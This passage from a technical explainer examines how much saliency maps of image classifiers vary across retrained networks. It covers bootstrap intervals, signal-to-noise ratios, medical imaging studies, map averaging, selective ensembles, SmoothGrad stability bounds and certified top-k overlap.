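Training more networks improves the estimate but makes the naive interval less likely to contain the true value. *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023) reports the same effect in simulations of a more complicated estimate, where the share of naive intervals containing the true value fell from 42 percent with 50 units to 29 percent with 200. Resampling units instead of pairs raised the share to between 90 and 94 percent.

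The images are a sample too, so both need resampling. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) does this for any table of data whose rows and columns are both samples. For saliency maps, the procedure is:

1. Draw as many networks as there are, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the images in the same way.
3. Average the scores over all pairs of drawn networks and all drawn images. A network drawn twice counts twice in its pairs with others.
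4. Leave out pairs of a network with itself.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

Step 4 matters because a network's map overlaps perfectly with itself. With five networks, an average of one fifth of the drawn pairs match a network with itself, and including these self-pairs would raise the mean in the example from 0.38 to about 0.50. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) describes an alternative that replaces each self-pair with a randomly chosen pair of different networks.

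Resampling only the networks in the example gives an interval from 0.20 to 0.50. Network E is missing from about a third of the draws, which average 0.50, and appears two or more times in about a quarter. The interval is wide because five networks are too few to tell whether networks like E are rare or common. It may still be too narrow if a sixth network could be even more unusual. With larger samples, resampling both networks and images usually gives slightly wider intervals than necessary, according to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), which also cites a proof that no exact method of this kind exists.

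Training more networks reduces the uncertainty more than adding images does. If the average score varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.15, a sample of 1,000 images adds a standard error of only 0.005, compared with 0.047 from five networks. Halving the uncertainty from the networks requires about four times as many networks.

Apicella and colleagues' error bars show the standard deviation across all pair-image combinations. They describe how much single scores vary and are not an interval for the mean. Apicella and colleagues also used resampling to justify pools of 100 networks. The share of networks in the Rashomon set had a typical standard deviation of 0.097 with 10 networks and 0.032 with 100. This supports the pool size for measuring that share, but they did not run the same check for map overlap.

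To compare two map methods on the same networks, one should compute the difference between their scores within each draw. An unusual network often affects both methods, and subtracting their scores cancels part of that effect.

### A fixed seed makes a map reproducible, not stable

Fixing the seed repeats the same training run. In the linear example from the beginning, always using the first seed produces a map that highlights the left pixel every time, but only because of that seed. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same point about results in general and recommends reporting how much they vary over several runs.

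Fixing the seed may not be enough to make a run reproducible. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with every controllable source of randomness fixed still diverged within 100 training steps on a graphics processor, while runs on an ordinary processor could be made identical. Summers and Dinneen found that a seed cannot control the random behaviour of a common graphics library, but that one can switch this behaviour off, which reduces speed by about 15 percent.

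A conclusion drawn from many maps can be more stable than the maps themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how much different models rely on each region of an image across a data set. Its main correlations stayed stable when the researchers retrained the models with other seeds. A study that draws such a conclusion should therefore recompute it for each seed, as well as compare individual maps.

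Apicella and colleagues recommend the following for anyone who trains and explains such networks:

- To make a run reproducible, record the seeds for initial weights, data order and dropout separately, along with the software, the hardware and any settings that switch off random behaviour.
- To test stability, train several networks while changing each source in a controlled way, and compare their predictions and maps as well as their accuracy.
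- If the final map combines several networks, show its uncertainty, such as the standard deviation of each pixel's score or how often the pixel was in the top $k$.
- Treat an image as uncertain if accurate networks disagree about it, instead of presenting a single prediction or map.

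## How much maps differ between trained networks, and what averaging them does

Woerl and colleagues trained groups of 30 networks that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training images. They used three architectures (VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101) and two data sets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (at 128 by 128 pixels). The 30 ResNet18 networks for Imagenette all reached a validation accuracy between 87.4 and 89.1 percent, so there was little reason to prefer one over another.

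For each image, they computed the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of every pixel's score over the 30 networks. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two over the whole map:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

If the ratio is below 1, the part of the map that varies between networks is larger than the part they have in common. The table shows the average ratio on Imagenette. (The SmoothGrad maps here average Integrated Gradients over noisy copies, not simple gradients.)

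| Map | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Simple gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, late layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

SHAP maps varied most between networks, on CIFAR-10 as well. Woerl and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, since a method that shows exactly which features one network uses will also show more of the differences between networks. Only Grad-CAM had ratios above 1, and even its late-layer maps reached only 0.816 with VGG19 on CIFAR-10.

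The ratio expected by chance depends on whether a method's scores can be negative. Thirty maps of pure noise with signed scores would have a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30} = 0.18$, because the noise doesn't cancel completely. SHAP's lowest score, 0.252 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, is not far above that. Grad-CAM scores are never negative, so they can't cancel. If each network highlighted a random half of the image, every pixel would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the ratio would be 1 although the maps had nothing in common. Grad-CAM's higher ratios are therefore partly due to the formula, much as its high SSIM in Ye and Farnia's experiment was partly due to smoothness.

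For a photograph of a golf ball, the simple gradients of two ResNet18 networks highlighted areas that hardly overlapped with the average map. Late-layer Grad-CAM maps of a dog varied less, but still enough that a reader might interpret them differently. Woerl and colleagues picked these examples by hand for their variability, so they don't show how much maps typically differ. How well the networks predicted an image's class did not correlate with its ratio, so confident predictions don't help identify which maps will stay similar after retraining.

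### What makes the maps vary

Giving all the networks the same initial weights raised the ratio for the simple gradient from 0.694 to 0.830. The order of the training images therefore causes much of the variation by itself, which fits Apicella and colleagues' results on images. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Woerl and colleagues also report ratios of 0.59 and 0.79 for two other groups of ResNet18 networks with varying initial weights, the second trained with a different optimiser. The difference between these two ratios is larger than the effect of fixing the weights.

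To study the effect of architecture, they trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, 20 for each design, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. Wider networks had higher ratios and deeper ones had lower ratios. Adding ReLU or max-pooling, which make the network nonlinear, reduced the ratio sharply. The simplest linear designs had the highest ratios by a large margin. Training them is a convex problem, so different seeds can't end up in separate local minima.

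Watson and colleagues found a similar contrast. Their classifier-based measure of consistency averaged about 0.33 for neural networks and 0.94 for support vector machines, whose training is also convex. The figure for networks may be too low, because they measured how well a classifier separates the maps it was trained on. If there are more pixels than maps, a linear classifier can usually separate any two sets of maps perfectly, even if they differ only by noise.

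### Two networks reading the same chest X-ray

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight map methods on two chest X-ray data sets, one for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one for pneumonia. They measured repeatability as the SSIM between the maps of two InceptionV3 networks, and reproducibility as the SSIM between the maps of an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet121.

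The best method on both measures was XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions of the image. SmoothGrad had the worst repeatability. The paper's supplement also contains two of the controls described earlier, the SSIM between maps of different images and the SSIM between maps from a trained and a fully randomised network:

| Data and method | Two InceptionV3s | InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | Different images | Trained and random network |
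|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, XRAI | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.814 |
| Pneumothorax, SmoothGrad | 0.176 | – | 0.314 | 0.565 |
| Pneumonia, XRAI | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.646 | 0.723 |
| Pneumonia, SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.184 | 0.315 | 0.253 |

Arun and colleagues count a method as repeatable if its SSIM is above 0.5, the midpoint between 0 and 1. XRAI passes on both data sets, but the controls support that result only for pneumonia. On pneumothorax, two networks' maps of the same X-ray were barely more alike than maps of different X-rays, with a corrected score of 0.03, and less alike than the maps of a trained and a random network. On pneumonia, the corrected score is 0.54, so the networks' maps share something specific to the image.

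XRAI's raw scores are probably high largely because it divides the image into segments before scoring them, so maps from different networks can share many segment borders.

SmoothGrad scored below the different-image control on both data sets. This can happen because both maps in each control pair came from the same network, and one network's maps can share a texture that makes them more alike than two networks' maps of the same image. A control that also switches networks would probably give a lower chance level.

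Black and colleagues used the same kind of control for simple gradients and found the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST. SSIM was 0.25 between maps from two networks for the same image, but 0.50 between maps from one network for two different images. The top five pixels, however, overlapped more for the same image (0.26) than for different images (0.00). So the network had more influence than the image on the overall look of the map, but less on where the peaks were.

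Their second image data set, microscope pictures of colon tissue, gave far more stable maps. SSIM between networks was 0.82, compared with 0.18 for different images, and the top-five overlap was 0.63. These networks all started from ImageNet weights, while the Fashion-MNIST networks started from random ones. But Arun and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights, so a shared starting point is not enough to make maps stable.

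They also compared the maps with the output of networks trained to outline the abnormality directly. The outputs of two such networks, called U-Nets, had an SSIM of 0.976 with each other on pneumothorax, far above that of any saliency map. Part of this gap may arise because a pneumothorax usually fills a small part of the image, so both U-Nets leave most of it unmarked. The advice to use a segmentation network to locate something is still sensible, because such a network learns from outlines that experts drew.

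Each repeatability score comes from a single pair of networks, so the reported spread reflects differences between X-rays and does not show how a third network would compare. Other medical studies trained more networks. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared five networks per architecture, each trained on a different part of a set of retinal photographs. The median correlation between maps was generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained chest X-ray networks five times with different initial weights, and the overlap between their maps and the regions experts had marked varied substantially. The overlap a study reports for one network may therefore depend on that network's random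 initial weights.

### Agreement that depends on the prediction

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) argue that two networks' maps should agree when both networks are right and differ when only one is. They divide the training data into equal parts and train each network on all but one part. They compare two networks' maps only on images that one of the networks did not see in training, because networks that have both memorised an image might agree for that reason alone.

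Their first measure, MeGe, covers the images that both networks classify correctly. If the mean distance between maps is $\bar{d}$,

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar{d}}$$

A MeGe of 1 means the maps are identical. MeGe depends on the scale of the distance. For example, halving all the values in the maps could reduce $\bar{d}$ from 1 to 0.5 and raise MeGe from 0.50 to 0.67, so a fair comparison needs maps of equal overall magnitude.

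The companion measure, ReCo, is higher the better a single threshold separates these distances from the distances for images that only one network gets right. An edge detector, which gives the same map for every network, would have a perfect MeGe but a poor ReCo, because all its distances are zero and no threshold can separate them. ReCo can be too strict, though. Two networks may use the same part of a dog to name different breeds, in which case their maps should be similar, but that similarity would lower the score.

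### Is stability a property of the network or of the method?

Elangovan and Ting argue that neither can be called stable on its own, and that a claim about stable explanations is valid only if it holds for several map methods or is limited to a named one. Their evidence is that InceptionV3 scored higher than DenseNet201 under LayerCAM but lower under Grad-CAM++, as mentioned earlier. A third network, ResNet50V2, had the lowest IoU under both methods, at 0.519 and 0.383 respectively.

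These numbers compare two stages of the same training run, not different seeds. Each network started from ImageNet weights and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on five classes of chest X-ray. Only its last layer could change during the first ten epochs, and all layers could change afterwards. Elangovan and Ting compared the maps after epoch 8 with those after epoch 19, so the IoU measures how far fine-tuning moved a network's maps away from those based on ImageNet features. With one training run per architecture, we can't tell how much of the difference between architectures is due to chance.

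Fine-tuning changed the maps of DenseNet201 and ResNet50V2 considerably, with little change in performance. DenseNet201 had an AUC of 0.995 at both stages, and ResNet50V2 went from 0.993 to 0.998. InceptionV3 is a less clear case because the early network was noticeably worse. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.767 to 0.965.

The reversal is weaker than it looks. The overall IoU is an average over the five classes that gives rare classes more weight. The table lists the IoU of InceptionV3 first and DenseNet201 second.

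| Class | Weight | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.775 / 0.617 | 0.688 / 0.615 |
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.806 / 0.833 | 0.622 / 0.816 |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.720 / 0.825 | 0.404 / 0.818 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.774 / 0.711 | 0.606 / 0.677 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.767 / 0.695 | 0.725 / 0.691 |

The same network leads under both methods in four of the five classes, and the order reverses only for pneumonia. InceptionV3's overall lead of 0.078 under LayerCAM comes entirely from tuberculosis, which contributes $0.528 \times 0.158 = 0.083$, while the other classes together contribute a slightly negative amount. Tuberculosis accounts for 141 of the 3,354 test images. Without the weights, the lead shrinks to 0.019, an effect that Elangovan and Ting call negligible.

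The results also depend on the similarity measure. Under LayerCAM, the correlation between maps is lowest for InceptionV3 (0.220) and highest for ResNet50V2 (0.403). InceptionV3 has an overall IoU of 0.777 despite this low correlation, which could mean that the highlighted areas are very large. The IoU counts every pixel above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each map highlighted a random 87.5 percent of the image, the expected IoU would be about 0.78.

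Woerl and colleagues provide better evidence for the claim, since they did use different seeds and had 30 networks per group. On Imagenette, ResNet18 had more stable simple gradients than ResNet101 (0.589 against 0.444), but less stable late-layer Grad-CAM maps (2.363 against 3.171). On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 was more stable with both methods. So which of two architectures has more stable maps can depend on both the map method and the images. A report of a stability score should name the network, the method, the data and the similarity measure.

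### What averaging removes

If seeds add noise to a map, averaging the maps of many networks should reduce it. Woerl and colleagues recommend this for anyone who wants to learn about the data. They average the maps of $n$ separately trained networks pixel by pixel, with the signs kept, so the noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They calculate that averaging 30 networks improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 5.5 and averaging 50 by a factor of 7, which would bring every method's ratio well above 1.

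Those factors follow from the square-root law, not from a comparison of separate averages. The same law predicts how such a comparison would turn out. Let $q$ be the squared signal-to-noise ratio for single networks. Averaging divides the variance of the noise by $n$ and leaves the common part of the map as it is. The expected cosine similarity between two averages, each over its own $n$ networks, is then approximately

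$$\frac{nq}{1 + nq}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for maps that differ only in scale, and about 0 for unrelated maps with signed scores. The table gives the formula's results for ResNet18 on Imagenette, with $1/30$ subtracted from the squared ratios to correct for noise remaining in the means.

| Networks in each average | SHAP | Simple gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
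| 5 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first ten networks. Reaching a similarity of 0.9 takes about 20 networks for Integrated Gradients, 29 for the simple gradient and 78 for SHAP. An actual test would train two separate groups of networks and compare their average maps.

Watson and colleagues, by contrast, report that ensembles of three to ten networks have the same consistency problem as single networks. Both findings can be true, because their consistency measure is sensitive to very small differences. Suppose the maps of two networks have 784 independent pixels and differ at each pixel by 0.3 standard deviations, always in the same direction. A classifier can combine the pixels and tell the networks apart almost every time, so consistency is about 0. If averaging ten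 networks reduces the difference to 0.095 standard deviations, the maps are much more similar, but the classifier is still right 91 percent of the time and consistency is only 0.18.

Averaging can't remove anything that all the networks share. Woerl and colleagues mention the architecture and the training settings, which also influence a map but carry no information about the disease or object under study. An average over 50 ResNets may still differ from an average over 50 transformers.

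### What the average map describes

In the linear example from the beginning, the average of the two maps $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ is $(1, 1)$. This average correctly shows that both inputs help predict the label, but each classifier uses only one of them. The average describes what this training procedure tends to learn from these data, so it is the wrong map for debugging a single network.

The average can also be an exact map of something else. Differentiation is linear, so for the simple gradient

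$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla S_j(x) = \nabla\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S_j(x)\right)$$

The right-hand side is the simple gradient of an ensemble that averages the class scores of its $n$ networks. A hospital that used this ensemble for its predictions could therefore show the average map without making the explanation less accurate. The same holds for Integrated Gradients if the networks share a baseline. It doesn't hold for Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero before averaging, or for ensembles that average probabilities or count votes.

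Taking absolute values before averaging preserves noise that signed averaging would cancel. If a pixel's score is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average signed score approaches 0 as networks are added, but its average absolute score approaches 0.80. However, signed averaging can also hide pixels that matter. If half the networks give a pixel a score of 1 and half give it $-1$, the average is 0, although the pixel matters in every network. Showing the standard deviation next to the average reveals such pixels.

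Averaging also stabilises scores sooner than rankings. Suppose each seed is equally likely to produce $(2, 0)$ or $(0, 2)$. In an average over 20 networks, the left pixel's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so a typical average map is something like $(1.2, 0.8)$ or $(0.8, 1.2)$. The scores are much more stable than a single network's, but which pixel ranks first is still random. Top-k overlap can therefore stay low after averaging if many pixels are almost equally important.

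### Selective ensembles

The groups of networks that can abstain, which Black and colleagues call selective ensembles, work as follows:

1. Train $n$ networks with different seeds, and let each vote for a class.
2. Count the votes $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the two most popular classes.
3. Compute how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both classes were equally popular, as with $n_A + n_B$ tosses of a fair coin.
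4. If this probability is at most $\alpha$, usually 0.05, return the winning class. Otherwise abstain.

With ten networks, the ensemble answers on a vote of 9 to 1 (probability 0.021) but abstains on a vote of 8 to 2 (probability 0.109). With five networks, even a unanimous vote has a probability of 0.0625, so the five-network ensembles in the experiments abstained on every image.

For any image, the mode is the class that networks from this training procedure predict most often. The probability that a selective ensemble returns a class other than the mode is at most $\alpha$. Two ensembles can contradict each other only if at least one of them returns a class other than the mode, so the probability of a contradiction is at most $2\alpha$. These bounds hold even when the mode is the wrong class, so if 95 percent of networks misclassify an image in the same way, the ensemble will usually return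 that wrong class.

In practice the ensembles did better than the bound. On all seven data sets, no two ensembles of ten or more networks returned different classes for the same input. In exchange, the ensembles abstained on some inputs. Ensembles of ten abstained on 5.9 percent of the Fashion-MNIST images and 3.2 percent of the colon images, and ensembles of 20 abstained on 3.6 and 1.9 percent. On a small credit data set, where 57 percent of the applicants got different predictions from at least two single networks, ensembles of 20 still abstained on 16.5 percent.

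The maps have no such guarantee. Black and colleagues averaged the simple gradients of the networks for the majority class and measured how similar the averaged maps were between ensembles. Averaging roughly doubled the agreement on their main measures, and agreement kept rising up to 20 networks, the largest size they tried. Except on the credit data, nearly all of this gain came from the averaging rather than the abstentions. The vote is weak evidence about the maps in any case. An ensemble of the classifiers in the linear example would never abstain on images like those in training, even though their maps contradict each other.

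## Making maps more stable by smoothing them

Averaging the saliency maps of 20 or 30 networks makes them more stable, but requires training all of those networks. SmoothGrad needs only one network because it averages the maps for noisy copies of the image.

A network with a single input pixel shows why this works. Suppose the pixel has a value $x$ between 0 and 1, and the class score is

$$S(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x)$$

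The score is almost a straight line, since the ripple never moves it by more than 0.01. The slope, however, is $1 + 2\cos(200x)$, which swings between 3 and $-1$. It is 3 at $x = 0.314$ and $-1$ at $x = 0.330$, only four brightness levels away. Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks the ripple and leaves the trend alone:

$$1 + 2e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}\cos(200x)$$

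| Noise $\sigma$ | Slope at 0.314 | Slope at 0.330 | Difference between the two | Distance from the original slope at 0.314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.005 | 2.21 | −0.21 | 2.43 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.73 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

More noise makes the two slopes more alike, which raises input stability, but it also moves them away from the original slopes, which lowers fidelity. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that ripples like these cause the stray dots in simple gradient maps, since ordinary training does not force derivatives to vary smoothly.

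Smoothing can improve retraining stability in the same way. If another seed produces the score $x - 0.01\sin(200x)$, the two networks' scores never differ by more than 0.02, but their slopes at $x = 0.314$ are 3 and $-1$. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.02$ changes both slopes to 1.

The averages in the table are for infinitely many noisy copies. With 50 copies and $\sigma = 0.15$, the smoothed slope would still vary from one random set of copies to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

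Smoothing removes only differences that change over short distances in input space. The two linear classifiers from the beginning have gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ at every point, so averaging over noisy copies of an input leaves both gradients unchanged. When two networks rely on different pixels throughout the neighbourhood of an image, their SmoothGrad maps still show the difference.

### Bounds on stability and fidelity

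Ye and Farnia turned this intuition into theorems. Let $M_{A(D)}(x)$ be the map of a network that a training run $A$ produces from the training set $D$, and let $\bar{M}(x)$ be the average map over all training sets of that size and all runs. Their stability error compares two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one sample:

$$\epsilon_{\text{stability}} = \sup_{D, D', x}\ \mathbb{E}_A\Big[\|M_{A(D)}(x) - \bar{M}(x)\| - \|M_{A(D')}(x) - \bar{M}(x)\|\Big]$$

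This is the most that swapping one training image can move a map away from the average map, in expectation over the randomness of training. For the simple gradient, they prove that

$$\epsilon_{\text{stability}} \le \frac{(2cL)^{\eta}\;T^{1-\eta}}{\eta\,(n-1)}\;\Gamma, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{1+\beta c}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $T$ is the number of training steps, and $c$ limits the step size to at most $c/t$ at step $t$. $L$ limits how fast the training loss changes with the weights, $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of that loss changes, and $\Gamma$ depends on the size of the weights and inputs. The bound decreases with more training images and increases with more training steps.

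For SmoothGrad, the bound is the same expression multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $a$ depends on the depth of the network and the size of its weights. The proof uses a formula known as Stein's lemma:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(x+z)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z\,S(x+z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The right-hand side contains scores but no derivatives, so if the scores of two networks differ by at most $d$ everywhere, their smoothed maps are at most $d/\sigma$ apart, however many pixels the image has. Unsmoothed maps have no such limit, as the two ripples show.

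The paper's introduction gives the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, but in the theorem this factor has the exponent $\eta$. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the bound only when $\beta c$ is close to zero. It lowers the bound by 29 percent when $\beta c = 1$ and by 7 percent when $\beta c = 9$.

The fidelity error is the largest expected distance between a smoothed map and the unsmoothed one. With $m$ pixel values, and a constant $\Lambda$ that depends on the weights, it is at most

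$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

So the bound on fidelity error grows in proportion to $\sigma$, while the bound on stability error shrinks.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The network is a plain stack of weight matrices and activation functions, and every matrix and every input has a limited size. For SmoothGrad, one also has to rescale the noisy images to stay within that limit.
- The training loss must be smooth in the weights. Ye and Farnia get this either from smooth activations and a smooth loss or from noise added to the weights in training.
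- The result for the simple gradient needs an activation whose slope changes gradually, which rules out ReLU. The proof for SmoothGrad doesn't need this, so with noisy training it covers ReLU networks too.
- The step size falls at least as fast as $c/t$. In the ImageNet experiments it fell by a factor of ten every 30 epochs, which is a much slower decline at first.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bound can be too loose to be informative. For a ten-layer network with the limits on weights and inputs set to 1, trained on 500,000 images with an initial step size of 0.1, the paper's formulas allow a $\beta$ of 3,100. The bound for the simple gradient is then about 600 after one pass through the data, although two gradients of this network can differ by at most 2. Doubling $\sigma$ lowers the bound by only 0.2 percent. In this example $a$ is 0.11, so SmoothGrad has a higher bound than the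 simple gradient when the noise is below 0.11.

A lower upper bound also doesn't prove a lower error. One method could have an error of 0.1 and a bound of 10, while another has an error of 0.3 and a bound of 5. Ye and Farnia could not prove a better bound for Integrated Gradients than for the simple gradient, yet Integrated Gradients had higher SSIM and IoU in all their comparisons.

The proof compares two runs that start from the same weights and draw their training samples in the same order, so it covers changes in the data, not the seed. The stability error can also be zero when maps are very unstable across seeds. If every seed is equally likely to produce the linear classifier with map $(2, 0)$ or the one with $(0, 2)$, the average map is $(1, 1)$, and both maps are $\sqrt{2}$ away from it. Swapping a training image doesn't change these distances, so the error is 0.

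The theory uses absolute distances, which shrink whenever both maps become fainter. If a class score always lies between $-1$ and 1, its smoothed gradient has length at most $1/\sigma$, by Stein's lemma. Heavy smoothing therefore brings any two such maps close together by bringing both close to zero. SSIM on rescaled maps and top-k overlap don't improve just because both maps get fainter.

### What smoothing did to the scores

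Ye and Farnia measured the trade-off by training pairs of networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As $\sigma$ grew, the average distance between the two networks' maps fell, but the smoothed maps moved further from the unsmoothed ones. This happened for both the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients.

They then computed SSIM and the IoU of the top 500 pixels on 512 ImageNet images, with $\sigma$ at 15 percent of the pixel range and 100 noisy copies. Each cell gives the score before and after smoothing.

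| Networks compared | Simple gradient, SSIM | Simple gradient, IoU | Integrated Gradients, SSIM | Integrated Gradients, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, separate training data | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 | 0.259 → 0.294 | 0.072 → 0.141 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | 0.141 → 0.180 | 0.053 → 0.112 | 0.249 → 0.279 | 0.064 → 0.150 |
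| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 | 0.172 → 0.202 | 0.031 → 0.088 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 → 0.167 | 0.035 → 0.079 | 0.208 → 0.258 | 0.041 → 0.109 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Smoothing raised IoU in every comparison and often doubled it. For the networks trained on separate data, it increased the overlap between simple gradient maps from about 57 to about 109 of the top 500 pixels, but nearly four fifths of the top pixels still differed.

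Smoothing raises SSIM less consistently. Between Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, SSIM didn't rise for the simple gradient and fell for Integrated Gradients. For Grad-CAM on separate training data, it fell from 0.872 to 0.846, while IoU rose from 0.110 to 0.158. Ye and Farnia attribute this to smoothing sometimes changing one network's Grad-CAM map a lot and the other's hardly at all. With different training recipes, both measures improved for Grad-CAM, SSIM from 0.729 to 0.754 and IoU from 0.070 to 0.165.

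Some of the gains could come from the texture of the maps. Removing noise can raise SSIM by itself, and the top pixels of a smoothed map may cluster on the main object, which would raise the IoU expected by chance. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because chance alone would produce 57 shared pixels only if the top pixels of both maps always fell at random within the same 9 percent of the image. Comparing smoothed maps of different images would show how much is due to chance.

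### A guaranteed top-k overlap

Experiments can show that smoothed maps are more similar, but only for the image changes tested. For input stability, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) addressed this limit in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* with a certificate, which is a proven minimum for the top-k overlap under any image change within an L2 budget $\rho$.

Their map, Sparsified SmoothGrad, discards the size of the gradients before averaging:

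1. Make many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Compute the absolute simple gradient for each copy.
3. In each of these maps, set the highest-scored fraction $\tau$ of the values to 1 and the rest to 0.
4. Average the results.

The score of a pixel is now the share of noisy copies in which it ranks near the top. (On colour images, the method scores each colour value separately.) A small change to the image can move such a share only so far. If it is $s$ for the original image, then for any image within the budget it lies between

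$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(s) - \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(s) + \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, as before.

If $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, a pixel with a share of 0.90 can fall no lower than 0.860, and one with a share of 0.80 can rise no higher than 0.851, so no change within the budget can reverse their order. The same holds for the 0.90 pixel and any pixel with a share of 0.81 or less.

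To bound top-k overlap using the guarantees for pairs of pixels, one sorts the shares and finds the largest $i$ for which the pixel at rank $i$ is guaranteed to stay above the pixel at rank $2k - i$. At least $i$ of the top $k$ pixels then stay in the top $k$.

Suppose $k = 10$ and the 7th pixel is safe from the 13th. Each of the top seven pixels then stays ahead of every pixel originally ranked 13th or lower. If one of those lower pixels enters the top ten, all of the original top seven must be there too. If none does, the only possible newcomers are the pixels ranked 11th and 12th, so at least eight of the original top ten remain. In either case, at least seven remain.

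The shares come from a finite number of copies, so one has to allow for sampling error:

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2m/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of values in the image, $q$ is the number of copies, and $p$ is the probability that the certificate holds. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and $p = 0.95$, the error is 0.395 with 50 copies, so two shares would have to differ by at least 0.79 to be ordered with the certificate. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the error to 0.031. The pixel with a share of 0.90 then provably stays ranked above only those pixels with shares of 0.73 or below.

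The result depends on setting the scores to 0 and 1. When Levine and colleagues applied the same theorem to SmoothGrad, with absolute gradients scaled to a maximum of 1, the guarantees were practically worthless. This seems to be because a few extreme gradients set the scale and compress the rest into a narrow range. Capping the top 1 percent of the scores and setting the low ones to zero brought the guarantees close to those of the full method.

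They also prove a simple rule for single pixels. If a pixel has a share of at least 0.5, meaning it ranks in the top fraction $\tau$ in at least half the copies, it is guaranteed to stay within the top $2\tau m$ when there are very many copies and the budget is tiny. This is because the shares of all $m$ values add up to $\tau m$, so at most $2\tau m$ of them can reach 0.5. With 8,192 copies and the budget and noise of the example, the limit is $3.5\tau m$.

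On ImageNet, they certified maps of a ResNet50 for 64 images, with $k$ at 20 percent of all values and an L2 budget of $\rho = 0.03$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is only 7.65 levels on the usual scale of 255, enough to change 58 of the 150,528 values by one level each. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, which could change every value by up to 8 levels, had an L2 budget about 400 times as large.

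A map with a weak certificate may still be stable under attack. In attacks on CIFAR-10 maps, averaging the squared gradients worked about as well as a version of Sparsified SmoothGrad, and both were much more stable than SmoothGrad. Yet the best guarantee for squared gradients on ImageNet was an overlap of only 0.00023. The CIFAR-10 attacks may have been too weak, since Levine and colleagues computed them on a separately trained network with smooth activations.

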